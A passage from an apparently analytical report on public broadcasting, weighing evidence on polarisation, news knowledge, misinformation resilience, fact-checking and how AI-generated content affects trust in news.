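All of these figures are negative, which is mildly encouraging for public broadcasters. But with so few countries, someone who wanted a strong or weak result could get it by making an analytical choice that sounds sensible.

The comparison also sets the level of funding in one year against the change in polarisation over decades, a problem that adding more countries wouldn't fix. A well-funded broadcaster that stays much the same might hold polarisation down, but it can't easily explain why polarisation changes direction. In Sweden, polarisation fell by 5.3 points per decade before 2000 and has risen by 3.4 since, although public television was well funded throughout.

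### Politicians and partisan television

Boxell and colleagues compared the polarisation trends with several other possible causes. The trend in affective polarisation most closely matched the trend in expert-rated polarisation among political parties, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the ten countries with data. Growth in the non-white share of the population came next, at 0.61. Countries where more people took up online news did not polarise faster (−0.26), nor did countries where inequality grew more (−0.46).

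These correlations come from the same small sample, so they call for the same caution. Politicians may also be following their voters. Still, people plausibly dislike the other party more when its leaders move further away from them. Germany and Scandinavia fund public media generously, but their parties also often have to form coalitions with former opponents, which gives them a reason to stay civil. Coalition politics, rather than public broadcasting, could therefore explain much of the correlation between funding and polarisation.

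Partisan television is more relevant to the idea that impartial broadcasters have less reason to inflame people. In the 2020 version, Boxell and colleagues pointed out that Fox News arrived at about the time American polarisation sped up in the 1990s. Older Americans watch more partisan cable news than younger ones, and they also polarised faster. But the channels may have grown partly because Americans were already polarising and wanted them. Across countries, growth in the number of private 24-hour news channels correlates only weakly with rising polarisation (0.38), which could easily be chance. The count also does not separate partisan channels from others.

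If partisan television makes people more hostile, a public broadcaster might not fix that. Americans have had public television since long before Fox News, and those who prefer Fox can ignore it. In Britain, impartiality rules apply to private broadcasters as well as to the BBC. If television has increased hostility less in Britain than in America, the rules may be a bigger reason than the BBC.

### Do left and right already share their news?

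A shared news source can give political opponents the same facts only if both sides use it. In *Nation Binding* (2016), Bos, Kruikemeier and de Vreese studied this in the Netherlands with a survey of 2,833 people. They sorted respondents into four groups by the news they used and compared the groups' politics. They found only partial evidence that people picked news to fit their views, and public broadcasting news attracted people from across the political divides. But a fairly large group used little news of any kind, which limits how many people a shared source can reach.

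The Dutch results support the first step of the argument, that a public broadcaster can attract viewers from opposing political sides. They don't show that watching the same news made these viewers like each other more. The Dutch may have been willing to share a broadcaster because they weren't very hostile to each other to begin with.

Evidence from the United States casts doubt on the later steps. In *Social Media and Political Polarization* (2020), a brief for the Swedish research institute SNS, Gentzkow argues that online echo chambers have been rare in the United States and their importance overstated. He draws on work with Shapiro that used records of the websites Americans visited. This is reassuring about selective exposure, but it is a problem for the theory that shared news reduces hostility. If the American left and right already overlapped a good deal in their online news, and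 hostility still grew faster than in any of the other 11 countries, then a shared source is not enough to reduce it.

Defenders of public broadcasting can fairly object that these browsing records date from before 2011, when many Americans still got most of their news from television, where their choices may have been more partisan. People can also visit a website without trusting it. A Republican who distrusts the *New York Times* but opens one of its articles counts as sharing a source with the Democrats who believe it. A public broadcaster that both sides trust could have a different effect, but it would first have to win that trust, which is difficult.

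### How many people want impartial news?

Impartial news can't reduce polarisation if people prefer other kinds of news. *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's 2026 *Digital News Report*, reports that 45% of people across 48 markets said they prefer news from sources without a particular point of view. Another 22% prefer sources that share their point of view, and 15% prefer sources that challenge it. The rest did not know.

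People also seem to want impartial news for others. The survey asked what kind of news other people in society should mainly get, and the countries where more people preferred impartial news for themselves were almost exactly those where more people recommended it to others. Some respondents may have answered this way just to sound consistent, since one question came straight after the other.

What people say they prefer also differs from what they watch. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen warns in the Reuters Institute's *Does the public want impartial news?* (2026) that some of those who chose impartial news may rely mainly on partisan outlets they regard as neutral. Fox News used to advertise itself as "fair and balanced", so a loyal viewer could honestly say they prefer impartial news.

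The 22% who want news that shares their views have disproportionate influence. They are more likely to follow news many times a day, comment on it, share it and pay for it online. They are also more likely to place themselves on the left or the right. This makes them attractive to publishers, and a partisan line is an easy way for a new outlet to stand out. The Reuters Institute's data therefore support the claim that commercial news has a reason to take sides. A public broadcaster that doesn't depend on subscriptions can serve the larger, less engaged group, although it will get much more feedback from the smaller one.

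Demand for impartial news varies between countries. At least half of respondents prefer it in 24 of the 48 markets surveyed, and it is the most popular choice in another 16. In seven of the other eight, more people prefer news that reflects their own views. Nielsen lists South Africa, Nigeria, Mexico and Thailand among the exceptions, and notes that journalists in some of these countries have a history of taking sides against colonial or authoritarian rule. People there may have good reasons to value a newspaper that takes sides.

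The preference for impartial news is weaker in countries where more people use social media as their main source of news (R² = 0.62). Social media may give people a taste for opinionated news, or people may turn to social media where there are few impartial outlets they trust. The relationship is weaker among individuals than among countries, which suggests that much of the country-level relationship comes from other differences between countries.

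By contrast, the link with polarisation is slight (R² = 0.14). The Reuters Institute measured polarisation with ratings from V-Dem, a research project in which experts judge how far each society has split into hostile camps. Nielsen suggests that polarisation might lead some people to lose faith in impartiality and others to value it more.

Some critics think impartiality is the wrong goal, either because it is impossible or because it leads journalists to treat a well-supported claim and a false one as equals. This matters for polarisation because people who watch the same broadcaster can still disagree about the facts if it won't say which side is right.

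### Does polarisation weaken public media instead?

The correlation between high funding and low polarisation could also arise because polarised countries don't support public broadcasters. When voters loathe the other party, a politician has more to gain from attacking a broadcaster that gives it airtime. Parties that rarely agree will also struggle to agree on a licence fee. Sweden fits this explanation. Polarisation has risen there since 2000, and the parties recently failed to agree on the broadcasters' funding.

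Polarisation can explain only part of the history of public media funding in the United States. American public media never had much public money, even in the 1970s, when the gap between the parties was half its present size, so polarisation can't explain why funding started out low. It probably does help explain why Congress abolished the funding in 2025, given how far apart left and right were in their views of public broadcasting. Because low funding came before the rise in polarisation, weak public media could have contributed to that rise, but the evidence from a single country is just as consistent with the two having little to do with each other in the early decades.

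The American funding cut hit some local stations much harder than others, so researchers could eventually use it to test whether public broadcasting affects hostility between the parties, as they could for trust. But the audiences are so small that any effect might be undetectable.

Polarisation doesn't seem to have destroyed the audience for impartial news so far. The Reuters Institute asked people in 40 markets about their news preferences in both 2020 and 2026. By V-Dem's ratings, divisions deepened in 29 of those countries over the period and eased in eight. Yet the share of people who prefer impartial news fell by only a few percentage points, and the share who want news that agrees with them also fell, by four points. If polarisation threatens public broadcasters, it probably does so mainly through the politicians who set their budgets.

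## Do public broadcasters make people better informed and harder to mislead?

In several countries, people who regularly watch public service news know more about current affairs than similar people who don't, probably in part because they learn from it. There is less evidence that public broadcasters protect people from false claims, and most of it is about news in general rather than public broadcasters in particular.

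Three outcomes are easy to confuse: knowing about public affairs, such as what a climate summit was about; rejecting false claims, such as that a vaccine contains a microchip; and worrying that misinformation is widespread. Someone who can name the whole cabinet may still believe the vaccine rumour. Someone who worries a great deal about misinformation may be good at spotting fakes, or may doubt everything, including true reports.

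### What viewers of public news know

*Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran, Iyengar and colleagues, 2009) compared news coverage with public knowledge in four countries. Denmark and Finland had systems built around public service television, Britain had a mixed system, and the United States had a mainly market-based one. Public service television gave more attention to public affairs and foreign news than the market model did, and people in the public service systems knew more about both.

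The comparison covers only four countries, so something other than the media may explain the difference. Denmark and the United States also differ in their schools and income inequality, and people in a small trading country have more reason to follow what happens abroad.

In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2012), Soroka, Andrew and colleagues got around this problem by comparing people within the same country. In 2010 they surveyed people online in Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, Britain and South Korea, asking each person 10 to 16 questions about recent news. Some questions covered hard news, such as the subject of the Copenhagen summit, and others covered soft news, such as why Tiger Woods had stopped playing golf.

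Well-informed people may choose public news because they already follow politics, which would make the broadcaster look better than it is. Soroka and colleagues tried to reduce this bias with propensity score matching:

1. Divide people into regular viewers, who watched public television news at least five days a week, and everyone else.
2. Use age, education, interest in news, and newspaper and radio use to estimate how likely each person was to be a regular viewer. This probability is the propensity score.
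3. Compare each regular viewer with other people who had a similar score but watched less.
4. Average the differences in knowledge.

They then did the same for the main commercial channel. The table shows the estimated effect of regular viewing on overall knowledge, in standard deviations. The last column shows the public figure minus the commercial one.

| Country | Public news | Commercial news | Difference |
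|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
| Norway | +0.47 | +0.12 | +0.35 |
| Japan | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Canada | +0.22 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| South Korea | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Italy | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.25 |

An effect of 0.47 is fairly large. It would move a Norwegian with average knowledge ahead of about 68% of the population. The effects of public news in Italy and South Korea are too small to distinguish from zero.

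Soroka and colleagues note that NHK has a reputation for being bureaucratic and intellectually aloof. Its regular viewers still knew a good deal more than similar people who watched less, so such a reputation apparently doesn't stop a broadcaster from informing people.

The British figures suggest that matching did not remove all the bias. Regular viewers of ITV, the main commercial channel, knew less than similar people who seldom watched it, but watching the news is unlikely to make people forget facts such as who leads Germany. The people who seldom watched ITV may often have watched the BBC instead, but that does not seem to explain the gap, because the negative figure for ITV is just as large in a regression that includes both channels. ITV's viewers probably differed from other people in ways that the survey didn't measure, and the same may be true of the BBC's.

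Soroka and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also ran ordinary regressions and got broadly similar results, except that the benefit in Canada disappeared and the effect in Italy became significantly negative. But the regressions used the same background information as the matching, so they can't correct for anything the matching missed.

Following the same people over time is a better test. Soroka and colleagues cite a Norwegian study of this kind, which found no evidence that NRK's news was more informative than commercial news. Another, in Denmark and the Netherlands, found that public broadcasting increased people's knowledge of the European Union only in certain contexts. The 0.47 estimate for Norway is therefore probably too high.

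### Why the benefit varies

Soroka and colleagues looked at three possible reasons why some public broadcasters seemed to inform people better than others. One was legal independence from government, measured with an index of 13 indicators, including the rules for appointing and dismissing executives. Rai had the least independence of the six broadcasters and the worst result. The BBC and NRK had the most independence and the widest gaps between public and commercial news.

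Independence may matter because journalists who don't have to fear a government minister can report more of what happened. Funding could matter too, because a broadcaster that depends on advertising may produce much the same news as its commercial rivals. Rai and its South Korean counterpart relied most on commercial income, and their audiences showed no advantage in knowledge.

The last possible reason was audience share. Many people see the news only because they have the television on before or after something they like, so a broadcaster with popular entertainment reaches more of them with its news. This explanation fits Norway and Britain, but not South Korea, where the main public broadcaster had about a quarter of the audience and its viewers knew no more than anyone else.

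The BBC and NRK do well on all three counts, so comparing six countries can't show which of the three matters. Soroka and colleagues say they can't confirm these patterns statistically, but the results agree with the evidence on capture.

*News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, 2026), a much newer survey, found a similar pattern. People who used traditional news, particularly the public broadcaster, were generally better informed. Those who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less and held more false beliefs. The old advantage of public news has apparently survived the move online, but it is still hard to tell whether public news informs people or better-informed people choose it.

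### What happened when commercial television arrived

Soroka and colleagues doubt that commercial channels would fill the gap if a public broadcaster disappeared, because foreign reporting is expensive and advertisers have little interest in hard news. Greece closed its public broadcaster, ERT, in 2013 and reopened it two years later, but the effect on what people knew would be hard to isolate because the whole country lost ERT at once, during an economic crisis. Italy and Norway offer better evidence because commercial television ended a public monopoly in both countries and reached some places years before others, so researchers can treat its arrival as a natural experiment.

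In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) compared Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's private television network before 1985 with similar towns that got it later. The network, later called Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s and showed films, soap operas and quiz shows, but no news. Whether a town could receive it early depended partly on transmitter locations and terrain.

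Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, about a decade after the towns' reception began to differ. His party's vote share was about one percentage point higher in the towns with early access, and some of this advantage lasted for five elections. The effect was nearly ten points among people who had been under 10 or over 55 when the channels arrived, the two groups that watched the most television.

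Durante and colleagues offer a different explanation for each group. The children grew up to be less civic-minded and did worse on cognitive tests, which may have made them more receptive to simple populist messages. The older viewers had become attached to the channels and kept watching when these later added news that favoured Berlusconi.

The Italian study offers only indirect support for public broadcasting. It measured votes and skills, not belief in false claims, and voting for Berlusconi is not a sign of being misinformed. The towns with late access also lacked a model public broadcaster, since the governing parties had divided Rai's channels among themselves. The study does show that light entertainment with no political content can change politics decades later, perhaps because watching it takes time away from other activities.

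*The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that turnout in Norway's local elections fell as cable television gradually spread in the 1980s, giving more households access to commercial channels alongside the public broadcaster, NRK. In contrast, *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (Sørensen, 2019) found that turnout rose in the places that NRK's television signal reached in the 1960s.

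Both results come from one country with one set of institutions, so national culture is less likely to explain the contrast. The effect seems to depend on the kind of television. But high turnout doesn't show that voters are well informed, since a rumour can also lead many people to vote.

Neither country's experience carries over directly to today. A household in 1983 went from one or two channels to several, while a teenager now has endless entertainment on a phone whatever happens to the public broadcaster. Cutting NRK's budget would therefore not have the same effect as the arrival of cable. The shift these studies measured has largely happened already, and public broadcasters have lost most of their power to show news to people who weren't looking for it.

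### An index of resilience to disinformation

Campaigners for public media often argue that it makes whole countries harder to mislead. Much of this argument rests on *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020), which compares 18 Western democracies. Humprecht and colleagues reviewed earlier research and chose seven conditions that ought to limit the spread of disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose.

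Strong public service media is one of the seven factors. Humprecht and colleagues expected it to help because it gives people more hard news, and people who know a subject rely less on their prejudices when they judge a new claim. It might also push commercial rivals to improve their own news, and draw large audiences to the same programmes. Humprecht and colleagues measured the strength of public service media by public television's market share and public revenue.

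Next they used cluster analysis to group countries with similar scores on the seven conditions. Twelve countries in northern and western Europe and Canada formed a resilient group, with Britain among them. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more vulnerable group, with more polarisation and populism and less trust in news. The United States was on its own, with a huge market, weak public media and a fragmented audience. (France is in none of the published groups.)

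Concluding from these groups that public media makes countries resilient would be circular, because the index is built on the assumption that it does. If two countries differed only in the strength of their public broadcasters, the one with the stronger broadcaster would get a higher total score, even if equal numbers of people in both countries believed false claims.

In a separate test, Humprecht and colleagues used regression to see how well the seven conditions predict the share of people in each country who said they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. In the table, a negative coefficient means people reported less exposure where the condition was stronger, holding the other six constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

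| Condition | How they measured it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Little populist communication | Votes for populist parties, leaders' speeches | −0.12 |
| Little polarisation | Expert ratings of society and online media | +0.36 |
| High trust in news | Survey | −0.58* |
| Shared audiences | Reach of the most-used outlet | +0.35 |
| Strong public service media | Public television's market share and public revenue | −0.16 |
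| Little use of social media for news | Survey | −0.62* |
| Small market | Number of internet users | −0.41* |

The coefficient for public service media is negative, as expected, but not statistically significant. Because the sample has so few countries, the margin of error is wide, from roughly −0.6 to +0.2. The data are consistent with public media helping as much as low social media use, or not helping at all. Low polarisation and shared audiences were associated with more reported exposure, although they were expected to protect a country.

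The regression may also miss some of the benefit. If a good public broadcaster makes people trust the news more, and that trust makes them harder to mislead, then controlling for trust removes part of the broadcaster's effect.

The bigger weakness is that the outcome measures whether people think they have seen made-up stories, which is closer to worrying about misinformation than to rejecting it. Humprecht and colleagues point out that people who believe a false story won't report it as false. When they instead used expert ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, only populism and social media use were statistically significant.

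### Trusting a captured broadcaster

*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extended the index to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, with data up to about 2020. Across the 20 European countries in this version, people reported less exposure to made-up stories where public broadcasting was stronger, with a correlation of −0.57. But the link was not significant in the regressions, where the coefficient for public broadcasting was 0.07 with the original seven conditions and −0.20 after the study added media capture and civil society.

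Of the study's four countries, Poland had the highest trust in the media, at a time when PiS controlled TVP. The original index would count this trust as a strength, but people who trust a channel the government controls are easier for the government to mislead. The index also counts it as a strength when one outlet has a large audience. In Hungary and Poland, that outlet was a private, foreign-funded channel that criticised the government, so the shared audience was a strength, but public broadcasting did not create it.

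In the study's regression, trust is associated with less reported exposure to disinformation mainly in the countries where capture is worst. This doesn't quite support the study's conclusion that trust combined with capture is associated with more exposure. The result makes sense if viewers who trust a captured channel don't recognise its falsehoods, another sign that reported exposure is a poor measure of whether people have been misled. With ten predictors and only 20 countries, even the statistically significant results are fragile.

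### Does following the news protect people from false claims?

Studies that measure individual beliefs provide better evidence. Nielsen's *Can news help?* summarises one he carried out with Sacha Altay and Richard Fletcher in Brazil, India and the UK. They surveyed the same people in early January 2022 and again a month later. Both times they asked about politics and false COVID-19 claims, and in the second survey they added events and claims that had appeared since the first.

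Frequent news users did not come to believe more false claims over the month in any of the three countries, although those in India and the UK became aware of more. In the UK, they came to believe fewer than people who used less news. This addresses the concern that news might spread falsehoods by reporting on them. For example, someone might learn about a bogus cure from an article debunking it, then remember the cure and forget the debunking. Frequent news users also gained more political knowledge in Brazil and the UK.

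The comparison accounts for age, income, political interest, trust in news and political leaning. It also follows the same people, so it doesn't depend on how much they knew at the start. But something else could still have made frequent news users more resistant during that month. The Indian survey was only in English, so it covered a small and privileged part of the population. COVID-19 was also an unusual subject because most news organisations agreed on the basic facts, which they seldom do on immigration or crime.

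The study measured news use in general, and much of the news people used was commercial. News reduced false beliefs only in the UK, which has by far the strongest public broadcaster of the three countries, but a comparison of three countries can't show that the BBC was the reason. The BBC World Service helped fund the research.

Nielsen and his colleagues found that using digital platforms mostly had no significant effect on false beliefs, while Van Aelst and colleagues found that social media users tended to hold more of them. Both results could be true if people who get their news from social media were already more misinformed and the platforms did little to change that. Good results for public broadcasters in surveys taken at a single time call for similar caution, because their audiences may already have been better informed.

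### A field experiment with news on social media

An experiment can remove self-selection by randomly assigning who gets the news. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) did this in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany. They asked everyone to follow two accounts for two weeks and turn on notifications. One group followed news organisations, and the other followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art.

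People who followed the news on social media learned more about current affairs, got better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news more, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*. They did not spend less time on the platforms.

The experiment needed to test people on true stories as well as false ones, because someone can fall for fewer falsehoods just by believing less of everything. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill*, a study of how media use affects susceptibility to disinformation, uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell true from false and how readily they believe things in general. Suppose Anna reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes nine of the true and five of the false. After a campaign warning her about fake news, she believes five of the true and one of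 the false. She now believes four fewer false headlines but also four fewer true ones, so a test with only false headlines would make the campaign look more successful than it was.

The usual measure of skill is

d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Before the campaign, Anna's skill was 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. Afterwards it was 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. She has not become any better at telling true from false. She has just become more suspicious, and it cost her four true stories.

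In the field experiment, discernment and trust rose together, so the news accounts didn't simply make people doubt everything. This is the best evidence that news itself can make people harder to mislead. It also suggests that news can work in small amounts among other people's posts, which is where many young people now see it. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (2025), a second study of France and Germany, has similar results, but it has the same number of participants (3,395), so it probably uses the same people and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

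The experiment lasted only two weeks, however, and participants may have read posts that they would normally scroll past. It also compared news with recipes and films, so it did not test whether public news helps more than commercial news. If any reputable news source would produce the same benefit, the case for a public broadcaster depends on whether the market would supply enough reputable news without one, and whether people would see it.

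### Fact-checking

Many public broadcasters also check claims directly. The BBC launched a verification team, BBC Verify, in 2023. ARD runs a service called Faktenfinder, and NRK co-founded the Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk with commercial rivals.

Fact-checks can reduce belief in false claims, at least for a while. In experiments in the United States, Britain and Canada during the pandemic, they made people less likely to believe the claims they corrected, especially people who had been most inclined to believe those claims. But the improvement faded, even among people who saw fact-checks repeatedly, and the fact-checks had little effect on other beliefs. A broadcaster may therefore have to debunk the same rumour more than once.

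Broadcasters also need to keep false claims out of their own programmes. In *Separate worlds of misinformation*, Nenno compared claims that fact-checkers had examined with the subtitles of four news programmes and six talk shows on German public television, and found 77 matches, including claims about migration and climate policy. In a summary of the findings, *Is public broadcasting an amplifier or a gatekeeper of misinformation?*, the research group SynoSys says that gatekeeping often fails, but that there was no sign of viral online falsehoods reaching television. The false claims on air mostly concerned major political events and also circulated elsewhere.

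Fact-checkers examine only a small selection of what people say, so the 77 matches don't measure how common false claims are on German television. But they do show that public broadcasters have most to gain on live talk shows. Editors can cut a false claim from a bulletin before it airs, but when a politician makes one live, the presenter has to know the subject well enough to object at once. A correction on the website the next morning will reach only some of the people who heard the claim.

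People who look up a fact-check, whoever publishes it, already suspect that something may be wrong. Earlier research reviewed by Humprecht and colleagues found that strong partisans tend to regard fact-checkers as biased and mostly share the checks that suit their own side. In Britain, where the right thinks public service news does more harm than good, a conservative who has just read a false story about immigration may take a BBC correction as a reason to believe the story. Including fact-checks in ordinary bulletins would at least bring them to viewers who didn't look for them.

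### The people who don't watch

The people who most need reliable news may use public broadcasters least. In the UK part of the panel study, people with no political affiliation, many of whom feel cut off from party politics, were more likely than those in the centre to believe false claims about COVID-19. Critics of public service news tend to follow little news of any kind.

An invented example shows how much this limits what a broadcaster can do. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 adults use the public broadcaster, and 10% of them believe a false claim about an election. Of the 300 who don't use it, 40% believe the claim. That makes 70 believers among the users and 120 among the rest. If better reporting halved belief among users, the total would fall by less than a fifth, from 190 to 155, because most of the believers don't use the broadcaster.

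Soroka and colleagues describe research showing that people with little interest in politics were still fairly well informed in European countries with strong public broadcasters, but knew very little in the United States. Many of these Europeans presumably saw the news because it came on between programmes they wanted to watch. Streaming has mostly ended this incidental viewing, and the experiment in France and Germany suggests that a news account in a social media feed could replace some of it. But the participants followed those accounts because researchers asked them to, and a broadcaster can't easily persuade people who avoid it to do the same.

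## What does cheap AI-generated content do to trust in news?

Cheap AI-generated content makes a reliable source more useful, but only to people who can recognise the source and still believe it. In an experiment at a German newspaper, readers who were reminded how good AI fakes have become trusted the paper slightly less but visited it slightly more. A public broadcaster might not benefit in the same way, because nearly all of these readers already paid for a newspaper they trusted.

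### Which costs AI lowers

Suppose a fire breaks out at a chemical plant. A reporter drives there at night, talks to a shift manager she has known for years and gets an old inspection report. A lawyer checks the story before it names the company. This work costs £1,700. Writing, editing, translating and illustrating the story costs another £300.

AI can do most of the £300 part for perhaps £3. It can draft the article in the BBC's house style, translate it into ten languages, and produce a photograph or video of the flames. It helps much less with the £1,700 part, because the manager talks to the reporter out of trust, and somebody has to correct the story or pay damages if it is wrong.

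Someone who invents a fire pays only for the £300 part. Before AI, the fake cost £300 and the honest report £2,000, so the fake cost 15% as much. With AI, the fake costs £3 and the honest report £1,703, which brings the share down to about 0.2%. These figures are hypothetical, but AI clearly makes honest reporting a little cheaper and fabrication almost free.

AI-generated fakes seem to be about as convincing as handmade ones. In an experiment, *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people trusted fake news articles equally whether AI or a human had written them, except that they trusted anti-vaccine stories more when AI had written them. So far, AI has probably changed how many fakes people can make more than how persuasive each one is.

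### How much AI already writes

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles through a detector called Pangram. The articles came from the websites of 1,528 newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

False alarms can explain very few of the about 17,000 articles that Pangram flagged out of 186,507. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but a rival detector agreed with it on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

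Newspapers use AI mostly where it saves them the most. Pangram's average AI score was 27.7% for weather stories, which start from data, and 4.3% for stories about war. AI use was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. AI use reached 31% in languages other than English, perhaps because bilingual outlets use AI to translate. Readers seldom find out. Only seven of 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed using AI.

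They also checked the facts in 100 AI-generated articles and 100 human-written ones. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quote or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. But human-written articles are so much more common that, at these rates, there would still be about twice as many human-written articles with such errors as AI-generated ones.

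Turkish newspapers appear to use less AI. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that language models rewrote about 2.5% of articles from 2023 to early 2026, with no clear rise. This estimate is uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human-written articles would produce most of it.

AI text is more common on the web as a whole, but estimates vary widely. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at 24% in August, using 5.1 million pages in many languages from 2019 onwards. Both teams used the same free version of the Pangram detector, although Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English.

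One difference is that the 10% is simply the share of pages the detector flagged, while the 24% includes a correction for its mistakes. The simplest correction is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, found that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If, hypothetically, it also caught only 60% of AI pages, then 10% flagged would mean a true share of (10 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1), or about 15%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction that lets error rates vary with language, length and type of site. The samples also differ, so the correction may not explain the whole gap between the estimates.

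New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of all pages have a publication date. AI text is much less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for sites at the centre of the web's link network and 27.5% for those at its edge.

Detectors are now good at telling human text from fully AI-generated text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the latest version of the detector Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts and caught 97% of fully AI-generated ones. The best general-purpose AI models did about as well. Text that a human wrote and AI then polished is harder to classify.

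These percentages don't measure how much news is false, because a local paper can use AI to tidy up an accurate report and people can lie without AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gets closer by counting "AI content farms". These sites look like ordinary news sites but publish large amounts of AI text with little human oversight and don't disclose it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, had counted 3,006 of them in 16 languages by March 2026. The number doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month, according to The Decoder.

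### How much a known source is worth

The amount of fabrication affects how confident a reader should be in news from sources she doesn't know. In a hypothetical example, she comes across 1,000 competent-looking items from such sources, of which 950 are honest and true and 50 are fabricated. She should be 95% confident that any one of them is true.

Suppose fabricators use AI to raise their output from 50 items to 950, while journalists still produce 950. Half of what a reader sees is now fake, so her confidence in an unfamiliar item should fall from 95% to 50%, even though honest reporting is as good as before.

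She also knows a broadcaster whose reports are true 98% of the time. When 5% of other items were fake, a report from the broadcaster was 3 percentage points more likely to be true than an unfamiliar item. Now that half of them are fake, the gap is 48 points, 16 times as large. Suppose she gains £10 whenever she acts on a true report and loses £10 whenever she acts on a false one. Relying on the broadcaster instead of an unfamiliar source used to earn her an average of 60p more per report, and now earns her £9.60 more.

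This assumes she can recognise the broadcaster's work. If fakers copy its logo and its presenters' voices, how much she can trust the logo depends on what share of the items carrying it are genuine.

| When half of unfamiliar items are fake | Chance that the report is true | Advantage over an unfamiliar item |
|---|---|---|
| Every item with the broadcaster's logo is genuine | 98% | 48 points |
| One in ten items with the logo is fake | 88% | 38 points |
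| Half the items with the logo are fake | 49% | −1 point |

If a clip reaches her with no logo at all, she can only treat it as an unfamiliar item.

The advantage also disappears if the reader starts to doubt everything. If she gives the broadcaster's reports the same 50% chance of being true as any other source's, she has no reason to act on them, although 98% are still accurate. Milder doubt can have the same effect when acting on a false report would do serious harm. Suppose the broadcaster reports that her medicine is contaminated. If stopping it needlessly would do four times as much harm as stopping it rightly would do good, she should stop only if she is more than 80% confident that the report is true. If her trust in the broadcaster has slipped from 98% to 75%, she will ignore a warning that is almost certainly true.

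### Do people turn to trusted brands or distrust everything?

As AI-generated content spreads, people may turn to news brands they trust, or they may come to distrust all news. The economist Filipe Campante reasoned that trustworthiness becomes very valuable when it is scarce, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, which supports the first prediction. The second prediction is that people who can't tell real from fake will protect themselves by believing less of everything. The Reuters Institute measured record-low trust in news in 2026, which fits the second prediction but could have many other causes.

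AI-generated content could make readers trust a careful news outlet less but use it more. In a model by Campante and colleagues, AI makes every outlet less reliable, but a careful newsroom can filter out some of the errors. For instance, a weak outlet's error rate might rise from 20% to 40%, and a strong one's from 2% to 5%. Readers would be right to trust the strong outlet a little less than before, but also to use it more, because the gap between their error rates has widened.

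*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected German daily that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email and some website visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

The website randomly gave participants one of two quizzes. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had made. The control group saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say which countries they came from. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28% of answers correct, compared with 88% for the control quiz.

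People who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in the media fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, half the fall that Campante and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of the paper. Trust fell for SZ itself, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid *Bild* and social media. Average trust in ARD and ZDF, for example, dropped by only about 0.02 points from 2.8, on a scale that ends at 3.

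The researchers could match about 6,000 people to their browsing and subscription records. Over the next three days, the treatment group visited SZ's pages 2.5% more often than the control group. This effect faded and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, about 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with 3% of the treatment group. The difference was about 1.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2 points.

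The AI quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for news, so the extra loyalty appears only in their behavior. Frustration with a hard quiz probably doesn't explain the results, because people in the control group who found their quiz difficult behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

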